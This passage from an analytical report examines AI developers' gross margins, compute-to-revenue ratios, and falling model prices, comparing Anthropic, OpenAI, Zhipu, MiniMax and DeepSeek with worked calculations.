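| Third, 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | 148% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04bn | $2.95bn | 145% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 72% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 48% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 58% |

Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue hardly moved in the second half of 2025, when both grew at similar rates. It then fell from 145% to 48% in two quarters, as revenue rose 5.7-fold and compute spending less than doubled. Revenue first exceeded total compute spending at the start of 2026. The 85% margin is an average for the first half of 2026, so it doesn't show this rapid change or exactly match either quarter. If serving customers took 27% of compute spending in both quarters, the margin was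 about 81% in the first and 87% in the second.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose by 78% and its revenue by 47%. The effect on the gross margin depends on who used the new chips, which can't be determined from the total. If customers still used 27% of compute, the margin was about 85%. If their share rose to 40%, the margin was 77%, and if it rose to half, 71%. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its existing capacity, which suggests that customers used much of the new compute. But it also said that it cut prices on its newest models in September "while preserving our margins". The best guess seems to be a margin somewhat below 85%.

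If the split of compute between research and customers had stayed constant, research compute would have risen from about 32% of revenue in the second quarter to 39% in the third. So training's share of revenue probably rose as Anthropic's profitability got worse, because revenue grew more slowly than compute. The reverse happened over the previous year, when revenue grew faster than compute. If most of the new chips went to serving customers, the share rose less or not at all.

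Anthropic blames the price of short-term compute for the third-quarter dip, while according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, temporary discounts on SpaceXAI's chips had presumably run out. The two explanations may overlap. PitchBook had predicted in June that the end of the discounts would be the real test, because the full price of $1.25 billion a month started in July. Three months at that rate come to $3.75 billion, or 38% of the quarter's compute bill. If the discounts were large, the second quarter's 48% was better than Anthropic could have sustained. Dina relays TechCrunch's judgement that the dip is more likely to be temporary. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so the ratio may not improve immediately.

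The ratio also depends on sales. The newsletter Understanding AI calls the slower growth of the third quarter the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances, and says demand for its coding tool and other products may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz thinks the company had weaker models for a while and expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5, released in September. Sacra estimates annualized revenue of $80 billion at the end of October, 18% above the third quarter's average pace. This gives his view some support, though any growing company's run rate at the end of October would exceed its third-quarter average.

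### Earlier reports of Anthropic's margin

Before the prospectus, outsiders had only leaked figures and projections for Anthropic's margin. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* relays a 2025 report by The Information, with two versions of each number.

| Period | Paying users only | Free users included |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, as reported | −94% | −109% |
| 2025, as first projected | 50% | 47% |
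| 2025, as projected in December | 40% | |
| First half of 2025, prospectus | 12% | about 2% |
| First half of 2026, prospectus | 85% | about 81% |
| 2028, as projected in 2025 | 77% | 75% |

A margin of −94% means that Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving for every dollar it earned, or about $750 million on 2024 sales of $386 million. Eighteen months later, the company had passed the margin it projected for 2028. Its revenue in the first six months of 2026 also exceeded the $15.2 billion that the same projections gave for the whole year.

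The last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The earlier reports define gross margin as the revenue left after server costs, while cost of revenue in a company's accounts can also include expenses such as customer support. Including them would lower the margin in the prospectus, so the difference in definitions cannot explain why Anthropic beat the projection.

The December projection fits the prospectus reasonably well. If the margin was 40% for all of 2025 and 12% for the first half, it must have been about 50% in the second half. The margin would then have climbed steadily, from −94% in 2024 to 12%, 50% and 85% in successive half-years. Cost of revenue was $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, would have been about $1.7 billion in the second, and reached $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

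Epoch AI used the December report to estimate that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving, $4.1 billion on training and $9.7 billion in total in 2025. It expected these figures to be close to the final ones because the year was nearly over. The compute estimates were close, since serving and training add up to $6.8 billion and the prospectus gives $7.3 billion for compute of all kinds. Free use or other internal work could explain the difference. Total operating costs were about $3 billion higher than estimated, at $12.7 billion. Epoch AI had worked back from a projected loss that excluded depreciation and similar charges, and such projections commonly exclude share-based pay as well, which probably accounts for most of the difference. A forecaster who had taken other costs from the leaked figures would have overestimated the self-financed share, even with the correct gross margin.

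### PitchBook's estimate of 44%

In June 2026 PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 29% for the first quarter and 44% for the second. Four months later Anthropic reported 85% for the two quarters together. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of gross margin. PitchBook relied on reports that Anthropic had spent $0.71 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend $0.56 in the second. It subtracted all of that spending, including research compute, which Anthropic leaves out of its cost of revenue.

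| Margin in the second quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| PitchBook's estimate, all compute at $0.56 per dollar of revenue | 44% |
| The same method with actual compute of $0.48 | 52% |
| Compute for paying customers only, if they used 27% of the total | about 87% |

Eight points of the gap arose because Anthropic's sales exceeded its compute bill by more than forecast. Its operating profit for the quarter was $974 million after share-based pay, while the projection PitchBook cited was $559 million before share-based pay. The remaining 35 points or so come from counting research and free use as costs of serving. PitchBook's method gives a margin of 45% for the full first half.

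PitchBook also guessed that margins were 15 to 25% on heavy users who pay by the token and more than 60% on light subscribers. Differences in how margin is defined explain these low figures less easily, because PitchBook tied them to the cost of inference. Even if subscribers had cost nothing to serve, a total margin of 85% would require a margin of about 81% on usage-based sales, which bring in 79% of revenue. Either heavy users cost far less to serve than PitchBook thought, or Anthropic counted a good part of that cost as research spending.

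The share of revenue left after all compute is a sensible measure, and a developer meets the break-even condition from Amodei's example when it is above zero. But a forecaster who uses it as the gross margin to estimate how much training a developer's revenue can pay for deducts research compute twice. Putting PitchBook's 45% into the formula for the self-financed share, with Anthropic's other costs at 53% of revenue, gives −8%. The forecaster would conclude that Anthropic couldn't pay for any training out of its sales, although revenue paid for nearly all of it in that half-year.

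## What is known of margins at OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 but has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know its margins only from documents leaked to journalists. In those documents, its 2025 margin is 70%, 43% or 33%, depending on which costs are included. Two of the three measures rose between 2024 and 2025, and the third fell.

### Three sets of figures

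OpenAI's compute margin covers only paying users. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) relays a report, based on one unnamed person, that this margin was about 35% in January 2024, 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. On these figures, the cost of serving paying users fell from about 65 cents per dollar of revenue to 30 cents. The Decoder credits cheaper chip rental, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier. The more expensive tier raises the margin even if serving costs stay the same.

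The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, below the 46% the company had forecast. The Decoder calls this an "adjusted" gross margin but doesn't explain what OpenAI adjusted.

The third set comes from OpenAI's annual accounts. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the main lines from audited documents that the Financial Times independently verified. Zitron is a persistent critic of AI companies' finances, but the figures don't depend on his opinions. The gross margins in the last row are calculated from them.

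| | 2024 | 2025 | Of which charged by Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn | $6.05bn |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | $10.59bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn | $0.53bn |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn | $0.04bn |
| Total costs | $12.48bn | $33.98bn | $17.2bn |
| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn | |
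| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | |

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, mainly because of a $41.55 billion paper loss on investors' convertible interests and warrants.

### From the compute margin to the gross margin

The cost of serving free users can explain most of the gap between the compute margin and the leaked gross margin of 33%. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion. About $4.5 billion of that went to serving paying users, which leaves about $3.9 billion for free users.

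| Step, 2025 | Cost | Margin left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying users | $4.5bn | 66% | Inferred from the leaked compute margin |
| Serving free users | $3.9bn | 36% | Inferred: total inference minus the row above |
| Other costs of delivery | $0.4bn | 33% | Inferred: whatever is needed to reach 33% |
| Microsoft's share of revenue | $2.6bn | 13% | Inferred from a reported rate of 20% |

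PitchBook (2026) estimates the cost of free users at about $2.9 billion. That figure raises the unexplained amount in the table from $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion, which might be part of Microsoft's share or ordinary costs such as networking and customer support. Under either estimate, the leaked gross margin of 33% is too high to account for all of Microsoft's share, so it probably leaves out most or all of it.

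Bergen relays that OpenAI had a better compute margin than Anthropic on paid accounts in 2025, but that Anthropic used its servers more efficiently overall. Free users also explain this difference, since Anthropic had far fewer of them. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* likewise describes OpenAI's total computing costs as still high relative to revenue.

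OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was 33%, below its forecast of 46%, partly because it paid higher prices for some of its computing power. In the summer of 2025 it expected to spend $6.6 billion on inference that year, but it spent $1.8 billion more. That overrun equals about 14% of revenue, enough to account for roughly the whole 13-point gap. OpenAI bought the extra computing power at short notice, so it paid for more chips and paid more for each one. How much of the overrun came from higher prices and how much from extra chips is not public. If the whole overrun went on chips that cost 50% more than usual, the higher prices added $0.6 billion and lowered the gross margin by 4 to 5 points.

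Higher chip prices would not necessarily have lowered the compute margin. If the extra chips mostly served free users, or if OpenAI's models became efficient enough to more than offset the higher prices, paying users could have become more profitable while the company as a whole became less profitable.

### Did the gross margin really fall?

The calculation above works for 2025, but its result for 2024 is harder to explain. A gross margin of 40% on revenue of $3.7 billion means serving cost about $2.2 billion. OpenAI's compute margin was between 35% and 52% that year, so paying users cost between $1.8 billion and $2.4 billion. That leaves at most $0.4 billion for free users, and possibly nothing. By the same method, free users cost $3.9 billion in 2025, about nine times the 2024 maximum. They got better models and new features in 2025, but that is a very steep increase.

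Another leak suggests that the 40% figure left out some of the cost of serving. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports that OpenAI spent $1.3 billion on inference in the first half of 2024. That is nearly 60% of the $2.2 billion implied for the whole year, though sales were much lower in the first half than in the second. The newsletter uses Microsoft's revenue share, from the same leak, to estimate that OpenAI earned at least $0.93 billion in those months, so inference would have cost up to 1.4 times revenue. A 40% margin for the year looks possible only if OpenAI counted part of that cost elsewhere.

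The audited figures also support this, since they show gross margin rising by 14 points. Much of the reported fall from 40% to 33% may therefore reflect a change in what OpenAI counted. The fall is weak evidence that serving models became less profitable in 2025, though people often cite it for that claim.

### Where the accounts put free users

The four costs in the table of steps add up to $11.4 billion, but the cost of revenue in OpenAI's accounts is only $7.5 billion. If the estimates are right, about $3.9 billion must be in other lines, which matches the estimated cost of free users. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI includes the cost of paying users and Microsoft's share in cost of revenue and records the cost of free users elsewhere.

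This reading also fits the 2024 figures. Subtracting Microsoft's 20% from a compute margin of 35 to 52% leaves 15 to 32%, and the accounts show 28%. It also fits common practice as described by bfirsh, a forum commenter who says he runs an inference company. He writes that companies usually count free usage as a sales and marketing expense, but could charge some of it to research if the data from free users are useful there.

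The payments to Microsoft are the main difficulty. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, but only $0.53 billion of its charges were in sales and marketing. If the cost of serving free users was in that line, other companies' machines must have served nearly all of them, which seems unlikely. Some of that cost may be in research and development instead, where Microsoft's charges were $10.59 billion, more than the $8.3 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for all of OpenAI's research compute. Alternatively, the cost of serving free users may be in cost of revenue and Microsoft's share somewhere else, though Zitron found no separate line for it.

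The choice affects the training share only if the cost of serving free users is counted as research spending, because some of what appears to be training spending is then inference.

### The training share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI spent 147% of its 2025 revenue on research and development, including researchers' pay, down from 211% in 2024. Microsoft's charge to OpenAI for research is a closer measure of research compute and came to 81% of revenue. Zitron thinks this charge was most likely the cost of training. The true training share could be higher, because OpenAI also rented chips from other suppliers, or lower if some of the charge was for free users. Using Sevilla and colleagues' estimate, the share would be 64%.

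If research compute was $10.59 billion, OpenAI's other costs, including cost of revenue, were $23.4 billion. Its self-financed share was then −79%, almost the same as Anthropic's −81% in the first half of 2025, although OpenAI's gross margin was 43% and Anthropic's was 12%. Outside finance was 160% of revenue. Some of OpenAI's costs were stock-based pay, so it needed less cash than that.

The accounts also cast doubt on Altman's claim that OpenAI would be very profitable without training. Cost of revenue, marketing and administration came to $14.8 billion, or 113% of revenue. Even if OpenAI had spent nothing on research, including researchers, it would have made an operating loss of $1.7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a slightly better result for GPT-5.

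Two of OpenAI's investors accounted for 9% of its sales in 2025. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid $867 million and Microsoft paid $303 million. This money counts as revenue in the bookkeeping identity, but a forecaster might not expect it to grow the way sales to ordinary customers do.

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found the leak hard to interpret. The totals are solid for a private company, but their division between lines, which determines the gross margin, is less reliable.

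### OpenAI in 2026

The only gross margin reported for 2026 covers the first quarter. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts it at 39%, up from 33%. The 33% could be for all of 2025 or only its first quarter, so it is unclear how fast the margin improved. For the second and third quarters, only revenue and operating losses are available. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen* gives the second-quarter loss including share-based pay. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, gives the adjusted losses for both quarters. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that the adjusted losses exclude share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. The remaining cells are calculated by adding or subtracting these figures.

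| OpenAI in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Costs before share-based pay | $12.7bn | $16.8bn | $20.9bn |
| Share-based pay | $2.3bn | $2.2bn | $2.6bn |
| Operating loss | $9.3bn | $12.3bn | $13.5bn |
| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 163% | 184% | 135% |

OpenAI's costs before share-based pay rose by about $4.1 billion in each of the last two quarters, while its revenue rose by $1.0 billion in one and $3.3 billion in the other. One would expect this pattern if computing capacity arrives on a schedule fixed in earlier contracts, but three quarters are too few to be sure, and some of the costs are staff and marketing.

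OpenAI expected to spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, according to Sacra. At a 39% gross margin, delivering its product cost about $3.5 billion in the first quarter, and four quarters at that level would use up the whole amount. By the third quarter, sales were 75% higher. To stay within its projection, OpenAI would need a gross margin of about 60% over the last three quarters of the year, even if fourth-quarter sales were no higher than the third quarter's. That is possible, since the company forecasts margins of 52 to 67% for the years after 2025, but it would be a large increase from 39%. OpenAI has more likely spent more than it projected.

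Growth in paying customers and advertising should help OpenAI's margins. TechSpot reported earlier in the year that about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users subscribed. By the third quarter, OpenAI had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, there are now about 11 free users per paying customer, down from 17. Advertising, which earns money from people who don't subscribe, had reached an annualized $1 billion by August. That is about a quarter of the estimated cost of serving free users in 2025, and free use has probably grown since.

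### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish audited accounts. Zhipu, based in Beijing, mostly installs its models for businesses and government bodies. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, is best known for its companion chatbot and video apps. Both are much smaller than OpenAI. In 2025, Zhipu's revenue was about 724 million yuan (roughly $100 million) and MiniMax's was $79 million.

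Zhipu's gross margin was 56% in 2024 and 50% in the first half of 2025, according to its prospectus. In that half-year, the margin was 59% on installed models, which usually run on the customer's own machines, and about zero on its cloud service, which resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Customers paid for most of the chips for installed models. The cloud service then became a larger part of sales, and the gross margin for all of 2025 was 41%, according to Zhipu's annual results.

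MiniMax's gross margin started lower but rose from −25% in 2023 to 12% in 2024 and 23% in the first nine months of 2025, and it was about 25% for the full year. Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax had its higher margin in the cloud, where selling developers access to its models earned about 69% in those nine months. Its consumer apps earned about 5% but brought in roughly 70% of revenue, so they lowered the overall margin, much as free users do at OpenAI.

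Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax could pay for its research from sales, so investors made up the difference. In 2025, Zhipu spent about 4.4 times its revenue on research and development, and MiniMax about 3.2 times. Zhipu's gross margin that year was within two percentage points of the 43% in OpenAI's accounts, but its research spending relative to revenue was three times OpenAI's.

### DeepSeek's theoretical profit

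DeepSeek published neither accounts nor a prospectus, but its engineers released 24 hours of serving data from the end of February 2025. No other developer had released such data. The calculation is in the same 2025 note that describes moving machines between daytime serving and night-time research, and it covers the two models DeepSeek was serving, V3 and the reasoning model R1.

On the cost side, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market. The engineers assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

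226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 for the day.

Revenue was estimated by pricing all the tokens at R1's list price. DeepSeek charged less for input text it had recently processed, because it could reuse stored results.

| Tokens processed in one day | Number | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, stored results reused | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
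| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

The engineers reported this as a profit of 545% of cost. As a share of revenue, which is how the other companies measure it, the margin is 84.5%.

DeepSeek earned much less than $562,000 that day because, according to its engineers, V3 was considerably cheaper than R1, the website and app were free to use, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. They did not publish the actual revenue. DeepSeek needed to collect about 15.5% of the theoretical $562,000, or $87,000, to cover the cost of the chips. If it collected 40%, its margin would be 61%.

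The cost estimate is also on the low side. It counts only the chips in use at each hour and assumes the others are used for research. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its peak, and paying for all of them around the clock would raise the daily cost to about $107,000 and lower the theoretical margin to 81%. Including staff, storage and failed machines would lower it further. The main uncertainty is in the revenue, but the calculation is good evidence that an efficient developer can serve a large model for a small fraction of DeepSeek's price, which was far below what American developers charged at the time.

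### The spread between companies

| Company | Period | Measure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Compute margin, paying users only | 70% | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Adjusted gross margin | 40% | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Adjusted gross margin | 33% | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Gross margin in the accounts | 28% | Calculated from leaked audited lines |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Gross margin in the accounts | 43% | Calculated from leaked audited lines |
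| OpenAI | August–December 2025 | Gross margin, free users included | About 30% | Estimated by Sevilla and colleagues |
| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | Gross margin | 39% | Leaked |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Gross margin, free users excluded | 85% | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Zhipu | 2025 | Gross margin | 41% | Audited |
| MiniMax | 2025 | Gross margin | 25% | Audited |
| DeepSeek | One day, February 2025 | Theoretical margin at list prices | 84.5% | Company calculation, unaudited |

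Different definitions of gross margin explain some of this spread. Counting free users would lower Anthropic's 85% to about 81%, and OpenAI's own figures for 2025 range from 33% to 70%. But Anthropic's margin would still be about twice OpenAI's on any comparable basis, so a forecast that uses one margin for the whole industry will be wrong for both companies.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and a margin of 39%, and Anthropic had revenue of $4.7 billion and a margin of about 81%. Their combined margin was 58%. A forecaster who applied 58% to each company would get their total gross profit right, but would overestimate OpenAI's by $1.1 billion and underestimate Anthropic's by the same amount. These errors don't affect an estimate of how much training the industry as a whole can pay for. However, takeoff forecasts usually depend on the largest training run at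 the leading company, so they need that company's margin.

Even the right company's margin can be out of date within a year. Anthropic's margin rose by 73 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, more than the gap between any two companies in the table. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast that reasonably used OpenAI's margin in 2025, when OpenAI was the largest developer, would have underestimated how much training compute the leader could pay for a year later. A forecast made today could overestimate it by assuming that Anthropic will remain the leader and keep its 85% margin.

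## Whether falling prices and competition will shrink margins

Anthropic earned its 85% margin while demand exceeded what it could supply. Meanwhile, the price of a given quality of answer from an AI model has been falling several-fold a year. Whether this shrinks margins depends on why prices fall. A developer that finds a cheaper way to run its model can pass the saving on to customers and keep its margin, but one undercut by rivals has to charge less while its costs stay the same.

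### Two ways for a price to halve

Suppose a developer sells a unit of AI service for 1 and spends 0.40 serving it. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, is a constant 1.5. Sales are then proportional to the price raised to the power −1.5, so halving the price multiplies them by 2^1.5, or 2.83.

| | Before | Price and cost both halve | Price halves, cost stays put |
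|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Serving cost per unit | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Units sold | 1.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Revenue | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Total serving cost | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Gross profit | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Revenue rises by 41% whether the developer cuts its price to pass on a cost saving or because rivals force it to. Gross profit also rises by 41% in the first case, but it falls by more than half in the second. A forecaster who saw only the revenue would expect the training budget to grow in both cases.

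The starting figures, multiplied by 100, match those of the invented company, which has other costs of 40. If it passed a saving on to customers and its other costs didn't change, it would have about 45 left for research compute instead of 20. After a forced price cut, its gross profit of 28 wouldn't cover its other costs, so investors would have to pay for all of its research and some of its running costs.

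A forced price cut also requires more chips for serving. The developer serves 2.83 times as many units with the same compute per unit, so if its fleet can't grow, the extra chips have to come from research. If the cost halved because the model needed half as much compute, serving would take only 41% more compute.

A forced price cut hurts a developer less if its starting margin is higher. At an 85% margin, serving costs 15% of the original price, so halving the price still leaves 35% of it as gross profit on each unit. With the same elasticity, total gross profit would rise by 16%. A developer that starts with a margin below 50% would lose money on every sale after halving its price, however many customers the cut attracts. A developer with Anthropic's margin could survive a price war that would ruin a rival with a similar product and higher costs.

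### The margin that customers will bear

A textbook rule connects elasticity to the most profitable margin. If a seller raises its price by 1%, it collects about 1% more revenue from the sales it keeps. It also loses e% of its sales, where e is the elasticity, and with them the gross profit they would have earned, which is e% of revenue times the margin m. The price is right when the gain and the loss are equal, so 1 = e × m and

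m = 1/e.

Maximising (P − c) × Q gives the same result, where P is the price, c is the cost of serving one more unit and Q is the number of units sold. With an elasticity of 1.5, the most profitable margin is 67%. The developer in the example has a 60% margin, so it charges a little less than its most profitable price of 1.20. The rule applies only when elasticity is above 1, because below that a seller always gains by raising its price.

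The elasticity in this rule describes the customers of one seller, who can go elsewhere, so it is higher than the elasticity of the whole market. Suppose two developers sell models that customers think are nearly identical, each at a price of 1 and a cost of 0.40. If one cuts its price by 10%, it attracts new customers and many of its rival's. At an elasticity of 5, its sales rise by 69% and its gross profit rises from 0.60 to 0.85.

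The rival matches the cut and wins its customers back. Each developer's sales are then up only 17%, from growth in the market, and it earns 0.59, slightly less than before. Either could still gain by cutting again, so both have a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches 0.50. At that price the margin is 20%, or 1/5, and a further cut would no longer raise profit. This is the forced cut in the table. If customers switch less readily, price cutting stops sooner, at a margin of 33% for an elasticity of 3 and 50% for an elasticity of 2.

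We can't tell from Anthropic's accounts alone how loyal its customers are, because in a chip shortage the opportunity cost counts too. Taken at face value, its 85% margin would mean an elasticity of about 1.2, with customers who hardly react to its prices. But the earlier chip-hour that brought in $15 was worth $12 to researchers. The margin over that opportunity cost is only 20%, which fits an elasticity of 5.

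### How fast prices have fallen

Most studies of AI prices track the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score at each date and fit a trend to its price. In a 2025 analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, with a median of 50-fold. Matching GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.18 in February 2025. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because their price per token understates the cost of an answer.

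Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with that problem by multiplying the tokens each model used on the whole benchmark by the price at the time. They covered science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best score at their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's figures partly to newer models using more tokens and partly to leaving out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

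The most recent estimate, by Emberson and Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*, is higher again. They estimate that the price of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They use the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reaches each score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

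The price of a task can fall even when the price per token doesn't. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models on hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% accuracy took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's price per token was higher, but the cost of the work fell about threefold. Generating fewer tokens also lowers the developer's serving cost, so this kind of price drop can leave its margin unchanged.

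Customers, however, mostly don't buy the cheapest model that matches an old score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how prices changed across all the models on sale. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, and used a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of the month. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

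The list prices of individual models fell only 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. So the index fell entirely because new models offered more for about the same money. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, with the arrival of cheap models such as DeepSeek's R1 and the small versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall.

| Study | Period | Measure | Fall per year |
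|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To early 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 – November 2025 | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023–2026 | Cheapest route to a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 – July 2026 | Price per token of all models, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |
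| Zhu | January 2025 – July 2026 | List price of the same model over time | 1.1-fold |

The price per completed task would matter most to customers, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs ten times as many. Zhu tried to measure this price but couldn't establish that it had fallen. The estimated annual change in the log price ranges from −0.48 to +0.79, and every interval includes zero. The main reason for the uncertainty is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The November version of the paper withdraws a per-task result reported in the first version.

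Developers' revenue depends more on spending by customers who want the best model than on the price of older capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each improvement needed a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning. A developer's customers can therefore spend more than ever on its newest model even as the price of last year's quality falls sharply.

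### How much of the fall came out of margins

If serving costs fell as fast as prices, margins would not change. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained some of the price falls, though it did not model the causes. Some of the fall in serving costs certainly comes from hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023.

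Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of competition by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of the chips. The researchers therefore treat the price trend of open-weight models as a measure of technical progress, and any faster fall in the prices of other models as a sign of shrinking margins.

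On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves a factor of about 1.15 a year to attribute to competition. If a developer with a 60% margin had to cut its price by that factor beyond the fall in its costs, its margin would drop to 54% in a year. On the mathematics test, the rates are 11.7 and 4.7, which leaves a factor of 2.5, enough to reduce a 60% margin to zero.

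The two results are too far apart to settle much, and the statistical intervals around the trends overlap widely, so competition might have had no effect. The larger factor can't apply to Anthropic, whose margin rose over roughly the same period, but it may fit sellers of mid-range models better. Prices dropped suddenly among models scoring 40 to 60% on GPQA Diamond, with no matching drop among open-weight models, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition was the cause.

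New capabilities seem to carry a premium that disappears quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a capability falls by about 66% a quarter when it first appears and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second fivefold. They suggest that the first developer to offer a capability can charge more because it is scarce, until rivals and better engineering catch up. The same pattern would appear if developers had more waste to remove from a new model, in which case the early fall wouldn't reduce their margins.

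Zhu's data include a more direct measure of the premium for quality. In the year to early 2025, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much. In the year to July 2026 it cost only 1.9 times as much, as one would expect if good models were becoming easier to replace. But this decline depends on six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Without them, the premium rises from 1.3 to 1.6 times.

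### How readily customers switch

Zhu cites work by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, who found wide differences in price among models of comparable capability. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many developers' models. Buyers evidently pay for more than capability, such as speed, reliability or not having to test a replacement.

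Zhu's figures give some evidence that customers favor models that offer good value for money. Across 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 86% when models were weighted equally and by about 95% when they were weighted by usage, so usage was concentrated in the models whose quality-adjusted price was falling fastest. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and its users are probably more sensitive to price than, say, a bank that has spent six months approving one supplier.

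The leading models are close substitutes, judging by user preferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, while DeepSeek had 1,424. The usual formula for such ratings implies that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to xAI's about 51% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. However, models are probably easiest to substitute for one another in short chats. One model has more room to be clearly better at coding tasks that take an agent hours.

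The way Anthropic sells its models makes it fairly easy for customers to leave. Murthy Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, notes that 48% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nearly 12,000 customers spend more than $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and they accounted for 74% of first-half revenue. Customers that large have the resources to test rival models every few months.

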